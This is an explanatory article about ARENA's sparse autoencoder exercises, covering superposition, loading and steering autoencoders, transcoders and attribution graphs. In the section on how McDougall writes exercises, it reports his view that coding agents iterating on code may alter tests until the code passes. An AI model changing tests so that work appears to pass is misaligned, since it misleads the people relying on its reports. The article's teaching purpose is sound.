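# ARENA's sparse autoencoder chapter: reading, steering, tracing and training

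## What the chapter is, how it developed and who uses it

ARENA's chapter on sparse autoencoders is a set of coding exercises by Callum McDougall that teaches programmers to break down the internal activations of a language model. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week London bootcamp in machine learning for AI safety, founded by McDougall. Its course material is public, so people can work through the notebooks without attending. The chapter belongs to the unit on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. From October 2024 the chapter was numbered 1.3.2. In early 2026 McDougall split it into 1.3.3, which covers individual autoencoders, and 1.4.2, which covers circuits, the connections between the autoencoders' units.

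### Superposition and the autoencoder

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its output to it, and after the last layer the model uses the result to predict the next token. Interpretability researchers want to read the vector as a list of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. This is difficult because most features do not have a coordinate to themselves. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than the vector has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

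Five features can be stored in a plane as unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart. The dot product of the stored vector with a feature's direction gives the reading for that feature. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1, at 0.69. (Vectors about 1.2 times as long, with a correspondingly larger subtraction, would bring it back to 1.) If features 1 and 3 are both present at strength 1, they read only 0.19 each, while feature 2, which lies between them, reads 0.62 despite being absent. The same correction then sets features 1 and 3 to zero and leaves only feature 2. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at once.

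A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this packing. It is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation vector x from the language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector x has d entries and f has m, where m is much larger than d. The encoder computes f by subtracting a fixed offset b_dec from x, multiplying by the m × d matrix W_enc, adding a bias to each of the m results and applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input as x̂, the sum of b_dec and the columns of W_dec weighted by the entries of f. Because training pushes most entries of f to zero, only a handful of columns contribute at any one token. Ordinary autoencoders have a middle layer narrower than their input, but this one has a wider middle layer. The lecture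 notes *Sparse Autoencoders* justify the extra width by noting that a layer in GPT-3 has about 12,000 dimensions, while the internet contains far more than 12,000 concepts.

Each of the m hidden units is called a latent, and its column of W_dec is its decoder vector. Researchers at first called these units features, which caused confusion because the same word also meant the concepts that the units were supposed to capture. A latent is a part of the autoencoder that a programmer can index and switch off. It may match a feature, which is something the language model represents, but it may also match only a fragment of one or nothing a person would recognise.

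The chapter uses three tools throughout. TransformerLens is a programming library for running language models while reading and altering their internal activations. SAELens is an open-source library for loading, running and training SAEs. Its author, Joseph Bloom, had earlier maintained TransformerLens. According to MATS, an AI safety research mentorship programme, he was one of its scholars under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Neuronpedia is a website that hosts published SAEs, with a page of evidence for each latent and controls for experimenting with it.

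### Three versions

McDougall released the first exercises at the end of 2023, ahead of ARENA's third run. He writes in *Intro to Superposition & Sparse Autoencoders (Colab exercises)* (2023) that he released them separately from the rest of the course after talking to Nanda and others in the MATS streams (groups of scholars under one mentor) that worked on interpretability. Only the last two of the seven sets dealt with autoencoders. The first three taught Anthropic's toy model of superposition, in which a small network compresses a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then restores them. Learners varied how sparse the features were, how they correlated, and how much each one mattered to the loss. McDougall wrote in the comments below the post that when the features become too dense for the network to keep them all, it usually loses the less important ones first. The other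 two sets covered the geometry of features and a link between superposition and double descent, in which a model's test error falls, rises and falls again.

The sixth set trained SAEs on the toy models. These are a useful starting point because the experimenter knows the true features and can check whether the autoencoder has found them. The exercises ended with neuron resampling, a method of restarting latents that have stopped firing. With resampling, the autoencoder recovered every feature. Learners first encountered an SAE from a real transformer in the seventh set. One of its latents fired on an opening bracket in code for Django, a web framework, and predicted that the word "django" would follow.

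Most of the present autoencoder material came with ARENA's fourth run, which ARENA dates in its impact report to September and early October 2024. McDougall greatly expanded the exercises during that run and on 13 October described them as two sets. The first, 1.3.1, kept the full theory of superposition. The second, 1.3.2, was much larger and opened with a shortened version of that theory, so newcomers could skip the first set. He recommended the second set to most people. He said it had five parts but described four, numbered 0 to 3.

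Part 0 is the shortened toy-model material, which he thought a reader in a hurry could skip. Part 1 is by far the longest. Learners load published SAEs with SAELens, run them alongside the language models they were trained on, and rebuild the dashboards that summarise what a latent responds to. They then look for particular latents in SAEs trained on attention layers, the layers that move information between token positions. Their test case is the indirect object identification circuit, the group of components that lets a model finish "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Part 2 is about circuits, and covers transcoders, which stand in for a layer of the model, and gradients between latents. Part 3 is about training and evaluation. Its case studies include a one-layer model trained on children's stories, OthelloGPT, a network that plays a board game, and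 the residual stream of Gemma-2B, an open Google model.

The exercises come as notebooks with empty functions to fill in and tests that check the answers. A companion notebook has complete solutions with their output, and McDougall suggests that people who only want working code can use it as a reference.

By 2026 the single chapter had become very long, so McDougall reorganised it and planned to merge the new version into the main course on 1 March. The work on individual SAEs went into 1.3.3, next to new exercises on linear probes and activation oracles, two other ways of reading a model's activations. The circuit exercises moved to 1.4.2 and gained a second half on attribution graphs. He estimated that each of the new sets would take one to two days, and the only prerequisite he recommended for all of them was 1.1, the first section of the interpretability unit, in which learners build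 a transformer from scratch. Because the numbering changed, 1.3.1 now covers linear probes, and a recommendation of "1.3.2" from 2025 refers to the long undivided chapter.

### How McDougall writes exercises

McDougall builds exercises by replicating research and then removing parts of his own solution. He starts from working code. For superposition he used the notebook Anthropic published with its toy-model research, and for SAEs on a language model he used a demonstration notebook by Nanda. He then works through the results, writing himself explanations between the code blocks whenever he doesn't understand a step. He did most of this for the superposition material and two other sets in one intense weekend each. In the SAE replication, he spent most of his effort implementing techniques such as neuron resampling on the toy model and writing code to animate that model. The animations also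 helped him check whether the resampling was working. He says he really came to understand SAEs while building a visualiser for them.

In the second pass, McDougall goes back through the notebook as a student would. He asks which idea he needed to write each piece of code, and tries to make exercises that test one idea at a time. For instance, a plotting function in Anthropic's notebook calculated a feature's dimensionality, which is roughly the share of a dimension that the feature has to itself. He thought the concept was worth learning, so he made the calculation a separate exercise. He turns the places where he got stuck into hints. He also wants each section to end in a plot or some model output, because passing a test is not very rewarding on its own.

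He chooses subjects that are active areas of research, teach theory and coding together, and don't need much computing power. SAEs were clearly an active area of research in 2023 and 2024. By 2025 Nanda was describing incremental work on SAEs as the tail end of a fad, though he still considered them a useful tool.

AI systems that can write the code pose a different challenge. Earlier editions of ARENA asked participants not to use coding assistants, because they needed to understand the exact matrix operations. In 2026 McDougall relaxed this. He now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to move quickly through the material and do by hand only the exercises that seem worth it. He prefers the course to working from a paper with a coding agent for four reasons: the notebooks run without broken imports or outdated libraries, the exercises guide the learner in a sensible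 order, they place each technique in the wider field, and some of them deliberately show how such work goes wrong. He argues that agents write good first drafts, but that with further iterations they may start altering the tests until the code passes.

The first of these reasons weakens as coding agents improve. The fourth is more durable, because learners who get a working result from an agent don't practice diagnosing a broken one. McDougall's own example, a failed steering experiment that the student has to explain, comes from another chapter, on emergent misalignment.

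### Who uses it

The best evidence of use comes from ARENA's own impact reports, which list sparse autoencoders among the topics of the interpretability week in the program's fourth, seventh and eighth runs. Those runs had 33, 29 and 26 participants. The seventh took place in January and February 2026, before the split, and the eighth in May and June, with the new material. In the seventh run, participants' average rating of their own competence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10. In the eighth, it rose from 3.7 to 6.4 according to the report's summary, or to 6.3 according to its section on the week. Confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 in the seventh run and from 4.3 to 7.9 in the eighth.

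These numbers are weak evidence about the SAE chapter. They are self-ratings without a comparison group, and they cover a whole week that also includes building a transformer, probing and circuit analysis. Participants also don't all do the same exercises. ARENA explained in its 2025 announcement of the seventh run that people choose from a large set after finishing the core work. A former participant who later taught on the course wrote a forum post, *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, and in the discussion that followed described five or six large notebooks for the last three days of the week, two of which they had worked on.

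Several participants in the eighth run also found the pace of the interpretability week more intense than the rest of the programme, and some reported that they and others had got only about halfway through the intended material. One asked whether ARENA should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. The week was still the most popular, but only 9 of 26 participants named it as their favourite, compared with 15 of 29 in the seventh run. The eighth cohort had more doctoral students and fewer software engineers, so the new curriculum may not have caused the lower scores.

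MATS has been close to the chapter from the start, but its scholars' use of it is hard to document. In their retrospective on the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues describe the remote training phase that Nanda ran from 20 November to 22 December 2023, while McDougall was revising his first exercises. Nanda lectured on SAEs, and reading groups discussed Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*, the second of which applied SAEs to a small language model. Thirty scholars entered this phase and ten went on to the research phase. Their description of the training does not mention ARENA's notebooks. ARENA states that some of its alumni became MATS scholars but gives no number. No count of MATS scholars who took the SAE chapter has come to light.

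In a September 2025 guide for newcomers, Nanda listed using SAEs among the core techniques that a beginner should be able to code on a small model, but said that writing code to train one is unnecessary. He called the introduction to interpretability essential, recommended the exercises on activation patching (swapping activations between runs to find which ones matter), and ranked ARENA's SAE chapter below both, as "worthwhile". He advised learners to skim or skip the chapter's first section and to learn roughly what SAEs are, their strengths and weaknesses, and how to use an existing one. He allows at most a month for all of this, after which he wants people to do small research projects. A learner who followed this advice would skip much of what McDougall wrote, including the training exercises.

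Other programmes teach from ARENA's curriculum, but the evidence rarely shows which chapters they use. OAISI runs ARBOx, a two-week bootcamp in Oxford, and advertised its second edition as a compressed version of the ARENA syllabus that included interpretability techniques. A teaching assistant who later recalled the timetable could not remember which notebook filled the last interpretability day, but guessed it was the one on SAEs. The fourth edition was due to run from 28 June to 10 July 2026, according to OAISI's *apply for arbox4 deadline may 8th* (2026). TARA, a part-time programme across the Asia-Pacific region, takes participants through the ARENA curriculum on Saturdays over 14 weeks, but its announcement does not specifically mention the SAE material. No university course has been found that documents its use of the chapter.

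### The case for replacing exercises with research

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* questions whether exercises of this kind are the right training. Its writer, by then a research manager at MATS, proposed replacing most of the teaching with four week-long research sprints, after an optional week on research engineering. Knowledge of the existing notebooks would become an entry requirement. The writer argued that researchers have to decide what to try and whether the result means anything, and that participants get little practice at this from small, self-contained exercises with a right answer and tests to confirm it. They also suspected that ARENA works largely as a signal to other programmes. Many participants had done safety research before they came, and at least four people had gone from the much shorter ARBOx to selective fellowships.

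James Hindmarch, who leads the ARENA programme, welcomed the sprints as an addition but disputed the rest. He took the success of ARBOx alumni as a sign that a structured curriculum makes people better applicants. He also said that research programmes are already common, while fewer programmes teach skills. Because people generally struggle to get through the notebooks alone, he argued, a programme that required them would be short of applicants. An ARBOx staff member agreed and cited a survey in which participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 to the statement that the bootcamp had developed their technical skills.

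The most pointed support for the proposal came from a former participant who had since completed MATS. This person thought the materials were very good but estimated that the really valuable ones would fit into a week. They found that solving the exercises had done little to improve their research, and thought coding agents made the details that fill the notebooks even less important. The lasting benefits for them were confidence and the people they met.

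Both sides can cite Nanda in support. The proposal cites his advice to move quickly to small projects, but in the same advice he puts ARENA's notebooks in the month before those projects begin. The two sides disagree about whether four weeks of sprints would help a typical participant more than four weeks of exercises, and nobody in the exchange had data on that. Hindmarch mentioned an unpublished look at applicants close to ARENA's admission threshold, which found that attending affected what they did later. He conceded that the signalling value of a place at ARENA might explain the effect.

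## Reading and steering a model with a trained autoencoder

The longest part of McDougall's chapter starts with a pretrained autoencoder. Each published SAE reads activations from one place in one language model. To choose an SAE, a user has to specify the model, the layer and site, the width (the number of latents) and the L0 (the average number of latents active per token).

### Loading an autoencoder and listing its latents

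In SAELens, one function call loads a published SAE, given the name of a release and the name of an SAE. *SAELens Training* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) uses the release "gpt2-small-res-jb" and the SAE "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" as its example. The SAE's name is TransformerLens's label for the residual stream just before layer 8, counting from zero.

The user then runs the language model on a prompt, saves the activation vectors at that point and passes them through the encoder. In GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model, this turns the 768 numbers at each token into 24,576, nearly all zero. The nonzero numbers correspond to the latents active on that token, which the user can sort by size and look up on Neuronpedia. Neuronpedia's *6-RES-JB* page, which covers the SAE for layer 6, lists a context size of 128 tokens, so a longer prompt may differ from what the SAE was trained on.

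### What the reconstruction leaves out

The reconstruction x̂ only approximates the activation x, so replacing x with x̂ makes the model's predictions worse. With one SAE that Google DeepMind trained on GPT-2 XL, this replacement raised the model's loss from 2.88 to 3.06, while replacing the activation with zeros raised it above 10. A user who switches off a latent inside x̂ therefore can't tell how much of the change in output comes from the latent and how much from the reconstruction error.

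The remedy is to compute the error term, e = x − x̂, and add it back after editing the latents. With no edit, the sum is exactly x. If the user changes one latent with decoder vector d from activation f to a new value c, the sum is

x' = x + (c − f)d

and everything else in the vector stays as it was. The explainer by Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, shows the simpler procedure, in which the edited reconstruction goes straight back into the model.

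The error term may itself contain part of the feature under study. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs that explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, which leaves up to 35% in the error. Switching off a latent leaves the error unchanged, so the model may still be using the feature even if the output stays the same.

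### Choosing among the published suites

Bloom released his twelve GPT-2 Small SAEs in February 2024, all on the residual stream and of the same width. According to the model page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, each was trained on 300 million tokens of web text. In an update to the release post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Bloom reported a bug in the method for reviving dead latents but judged the SAEs still quite good.

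Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, from later in 2024, covers the larger Gemma 2 models. It has SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent.

McDougall, by then at Google, led the successor. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which have from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. Four selected layers have SAEs in more sizes, with up to a million latents on the residual stream. Each SAE also has a version finetuned for the chat model, using the Gemma models' own replies to users' prompts. Google DeepMind promised in a footnote to *Announcing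 Gemma Scope 2* that the ARENA material would switch to this suite.

Google's *Gemma Scope 2* model page recommends a width of 64k or 256k (the 262k size) and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60 for most purposes. For steering and for finding latents tied to a behaviour, Google DeepMind suggests the 262k width with the same L0. A wider SAE tends to split a general latent into several specific ones. A higher L0 gives a more faithful reconstruction but more latents to read at every token. McDougall and colleagues found that raising either width or L0 improved the reconstruction without much effect on how interpretable the latents were, so the reason to choose a medium L0 is mostly the convenience of having fewer latents to read.

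Identifiers also need checking. The loading example on Google's page for the 4-billion-parameter model specifies layer 12 from the folder of selected layers, but the technical paper lists layers 9, 17, 22 and 29 for a model of that size.

### Building a dashboard

To build a latent's dashboard, a program runs the language model and the SAE over a large sample of text and records the latent's activation at every token.

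The most persuasive part is usually the list of texts on which the latent fired most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations were essentially all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its weaker activations also covered other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming a latent after its top examples gives "a false sense of security", since most of the text that activates this one has nothing to do with the bridge. Both descriptions can be right because strong activations are rare.

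Sampling from the whole range of activations reveals the problem. Anthropic's researchers divided the range between zero and the maximum into equal bands and drew examples from each. They also had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations per latent, from 0 for irrelevant text to 3 for a clean match. Strong activations matched the proposed meaning well and weak ones less so. This did not worry the researchers much, because the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also warns that its samples contained none of the chat data used to finetune Claude, so they may give a poor picture of latents related to conversation.

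A histogram of a latent's non-zero activations shows how typical its top examples are. If the maximum is 40 but most of the activations are below 5, the top examples describe only a small tail. Another check is the latent's density, the share of all tokens on which it fires. A latent that fires on one token in five is unlikely to represent something as specific as a particular bridge. In tests on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues found that latents that fire more often are slightly less interpretable.

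The histogram and the density don't show when the latent fails to activate on relevant text. Anthropic's team found such failures hard to measure for abstract features. As a basic check, they ran the model on the opening of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge latent had the highest average activation in each one.

The next part of the dashboard lists the tokens that the latent directly promotes or suppresses. The unembedding matrix W_U converts the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, so multiplying the latent's decoder vector by W_U gives this list. It leaves out anything that later layers do with the latent. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example from layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model. The latent fires on the word "primary", and its top output tokens are also forms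 of "primary". Amplifying the latent strongly, however, made the model write "school" again and again, as if "primary" had been the previous word.

Finally, a language model reads the top texts and proposes a label. This saves a lot of work, but any bias in those texts carries over to the label. To test labels, McDougall and colleagues give a model the proposed explanation and a shuffled set of passages, and ask it which ones make the latent fire. The test's difficulty depends on the passages, and a set that leaves out weak activations will favour labels that are too narrow. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) add in *AxBench* that Neuronpedia's automatic labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract patterns.

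### Finding the latents behind an answer

Sometimes the user starts from a model's answer and wants to know which latents produced it. The chapter's test case is the indirect object task, which works well for this because it has two obvious candidate answers. Given "John and Mary went to the shop; John gave a bag to", GPT-2 Small should assign "Mary" a higher logit than "John". The difference between the two logits measures how strongly the model favors the right name.

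To answer, the model has to carry information from the earlier names to the last token, so it makes sense to look at SAEs trained on attention layers. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, a report from the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, released such SAEs for every layer. Their reconstructions often recovered more than 80% of the loss, meaning that they avoided most of the increase in loss that deleting the layer's output would cause.

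The user lists the latents active at the last token and works out how much each one pushes towards "Mary". An attention SAE usually reads the outputs of the layer's attention heads (the units that each move information in their own way) before the layer's output matrix W_O has combined them. The decoder vector d therefore has to pass through W_O to become a direction in the residual stream. If f is the latent's activation and u is the unembedding vector for "Mary" minus the one for "John", then

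contribution = f × (W_O d) · u

Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 and its direction scores 0.3 on the Mary-minus-John direction. It adds 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the logit difference. Another latent with an activation of 10 but a score of only 0.02 adds 0.2. Sorting by activation would put the second latent first, although it affects the answer much less.

This calculation ignores the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model applies W_U. The scaling is the same for all latents at a given token, so it doesn't change their ranking, but 1.2 is not the exact change in the output.

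The decoder vector also indicates which heads the latent's information came from. The SAE's input is the heads' outputs joined end to end, so the vector has one segment for each head, and a segment with a large norm indicates that its head contributes heavily to the latent.

To check the calculation, the user can switch the latent off, keep the error term and run the model again. If the logit difference falls by much less than predicted, later layers may be making up for the loss. Trying other names shows whether the latent is specific to Mary or applies to any name that appears only once.

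Direct contributions show only part of the mechanism. A latent that registers the repetition of "John" may influence the answer only by changing which positions later attention layers attend to. Its direct contribution to "Mary" could then be close to zero even if the model would fail without it. Finding latents like this requires tracing effects from one latent to another.

### Steering

Steering turns a latent into a control. The usual method adds a multiple of the decoder vector to the activation at each token:

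x' = x + αd

The number α sets the strength, and a negative value suppresses the concept. Clamping instead fixes the latent's activation at a chosen value c. With the error term in place, this is the same as adding (c − f)d, so clamping adds less where the concept is already present. If the latent is at 4 on one token and 0 on the next, clamping it to 10 adds 6d and then 10d, while steering with α = 10 adds 10d both times.

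A sensible α depends on the latent, because activations vary widely in scale. Researchers often express α as a multiple of the latent's maximum activation on ordinary text. They then try a range of values on some prompts, pick the one that brings in the concept with the least harm to the text, and test it on other prompts. Too small an α has no visible effect, while too large an α makes the text incoherent. With a latent for hair, Arad and colleagues got a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair at a moderate strength and the word "hair" repeated at a high one. Wu and colleagues found that the model followed instructions less well as the strength rose, with every steering method they used.

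Large models can also recover from steering mid-answer. In an example from *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B a question about probability while steering it towards "body positions". The model went off topic and then corrected itself, although its new attempt still contained a stray reference to optics.

The best-known example of steering is from May 2024. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's team clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation at every token, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The company then put a version of the steered model online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when users asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

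Another experiment in the same work shows how steering can test an interpretation. One latent fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on other programming errors, such as division by zero. When the researchers clamped it to three times its maximum on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. These runs showed that the latent not only responds to errors, as the dashboard had shown, but can also make the model behave as if an error were present or absent.

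Anthropic's team usually had to push latents beyond any value they had seen in ordinary text, so the results are better evidence of what a direction can do than of its everyday role. Smaller models may not produce coherent text at such values. In an attempt to repeat the demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B with an Eiffel Tower latent, the best strength was about twice the maximum activation, or half the typical length of the activation vector, and much higher values produced gibberish.

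Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested steering on GPT-2 XL in the same year. An existing method took the activations for "Anger", subtracted those for "Calm" and added the result while the model continued "I think you're". The team used an SAE to break down the activation for "Anger" and found one latent that clearly represented anger. Adding only this latent produced more angry completions than the existing method at the same level of damage to the model's predictions.

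In a similar experiment with weddings, picking latents by their apparent meaning failed, although it had worked for anger. The latents that looked relevant made a much worse steering vector than the original, but removing irrelevant ones, such as those for spaces, improved the original.

### How steering compares with simpler methods

These tests covered a handful of concepts. Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat models. They took the concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. Each method had to make the model include each concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

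SAE steering did badly, averaging 0.165 over the four layers against 0.894 for prompting. It also scored below difference-in-means (0.239), which subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Difference-in-means and most of the other methods had 144 labelled examples per concept, whereas the SAE relied on its automatic label.

However, labelled data did not improve the SAE's steering. When Wu's team used the examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

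Arad and colleagues offered an explanation in May 2025. Some latents mainly respond to what is in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both. To find the second kind, they proposed an output score, which is computed by amplifying a latent on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and measuring how likely the model becomes to produce the tokens that the latent should promote. Keeping only high-scoring latents considerably improved results on the 9-billion-parameter model.

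| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (finetuning a small set of added weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad's team describes the gain as two- to threefold, but the comparison is with Wu's figures. The team's own unfiltered results were already higher than Wu's, so part of the gain must come from other differences in the set-up. Filtering also discards concepts. In the team's wider sample of latents, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60%. The latent for a concept someone needs may be among those removed, while prompting still works.

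Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed weak SAE steering to poor labels. They matched latents to the tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts and kept the best 50 pairs. On several of the forums they tested, SAE steering performed almost as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. Their selection also favours concepts that the SAE captures well. Removing the output score from their procedure made only a modest difference, which suggests that better labels can provide much of the benefit of Arad's filter.

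Researchers haven't settled on the best way to choose latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not optimal, and that it could help to add related latents that the SAE has split the same concept into. Jørgensen and Hansen don't expect any of this to make SAEs competitive with prompting in practice. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" and think it is mainly useful in research, for checking whether a latent's label is right.

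## Tracing circuits between latents

Some latents affect an answer only through other latents, so a list of direct contributions misses them. In the exercises now numbered 1.4.2, learners learn to find these indirect effects, starting with a single link between two latents and building up to a map of the links behind a whole answer.

### Gradients between latents

Take latent i in an SAE at an early layer and latent j in an SAE at a later one, with activations a_i and a_j on some prompt. The estimated effect of i on j is

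effect = a_i × ∂a_j/∂a_i

To calculate it, a programmer writes the early activation as the first SAE's reconstruction plus its error term, so everything later in the model depends on the latents. The model then runs as far as the second SAE. A backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) from a_j gives the derivative of a_j with respect to every early latent at once.

The product estimates how far a_j would fall if a_i went to zero, assuming the derivative stays constant as a_i falls. If a_i is 5 and the derivative is 0.4, the estimate is 2.0. But if a_i affects a_j only through a single neuron that stops firing once a_i drops below 4, a_j falls only while a_i drops from 5 to 4, and the true fall is 0.4. The derivative is also zero whenever latent j is inactive, so the calculation can't show what is keeping j inactive.

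In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built causal graphs of SAE latents for behaviours such as subject–verb agreement. MLP layers are a problem for such graphs. An SAE latent usually corresponds to a combination of very many MLP neurons, and which of them fire depends on everything else at that token, so the derivative of one latent with respect to another changes from prompt to prompt. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one input. The gradient doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent, or whether Polish ones always do.

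### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by standing in for the MLP layer. It has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises the squared difference between TC(x) and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the activations z. Since each latent now writes a fixed vector and reads along a fixed vector, the direct link between two latents at the same token is simple. If z_i is the earlier latent's activation, d_i its decoder vector and e_j the later latent's encoder vector, then

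contribution = z_i × (d_i · e_j)

Only z_i depends on the prompt. If z_i is 2.0 and the dot product is 0.5, the earlier latent contributes 1.0 to the later one's pre-activation, the number that goes into the ReLU. If the total pre-activation is 1.6, the other 0.6 comes from elsewhere, such as other latents, the token itself or the bias. With the earlier latent switched off, the later one would still activate at 0.6, but a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.8 would output zero.

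The fixed part can be informative without any text. Dunefsky's team multiplied one latent's encoder vector by GPT-2 Small's token embeddings to see which tokens would activate it. The top results included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which pointed to Polish surnames. However, a large dot product doesn't prove that a link is ever used. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports many strong links between latents that never fired together in the sampled text.

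Transcoder latents seem to be about as interpretable as SAE latents. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky's team judged 41 of 50 transcoder latents interpretable, and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

Researchers have since developed two main variants. A skip transcoder adds a linear term, W_skip x, to handle the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip transcoders offer a better trade-off than SAEs between interpretable latents and damage to the model's predictions. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so it can represent a concept once where per-layer transcoders need a chain of near-copies. Ameisen's team tested both kinds on an analogy about capital cities. They found a path of seven Copenhagen latents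 with per-layer transcoders, and the cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to latents in layer 1.

Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million latents for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on an H100 data-centre chip, and one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter model would take 3,844 hours. Gemma Scope 2 provides skip transcoders for all five of its models, but cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest.

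The evidence on skip connections is mixed. McDougall and colleagues compared graphs for a single prompt on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and found that skip connections concentrated the influence in fewer latents. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint replication by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups, found that skip connections reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 without producing better graphs, but gave some net benefit on a small Llama model.

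### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph combines these links into an account of one prediction. Anthropic introduced the method in March 2025 in two papers, both co-authored by McDougall. *Circuit Tracing* explains it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph's nodes are the latents active on the prompt, the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and the reconstruction errors.

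The first step is to replace every MLP layer with transcoders. The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. With Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder, the replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the test was harder than ordinary text.

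The second step is to run the original model on the prompt and hold its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. Information then moves between tokens linearly, so the effects of latents on one another's pre-activations add up, but this means the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out why the model looked there, which is presumably that "Aunt" came just before it. On a multiple-choice question, the graph also left out how the model recognised the right option. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention patterns, and in 2026 Neuronpedia added a tool from the OpenMOSS group that also traces attention.

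The third step adds an error node at each token and layer, containing whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. The corrected replacement model then matches the original exactly on this prompt, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this is because the error nodes absorb everything the transcoders miss. An error node has outgoing links but no incoming ones, so tracing stops there. When Anthropic's team gave Claude a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

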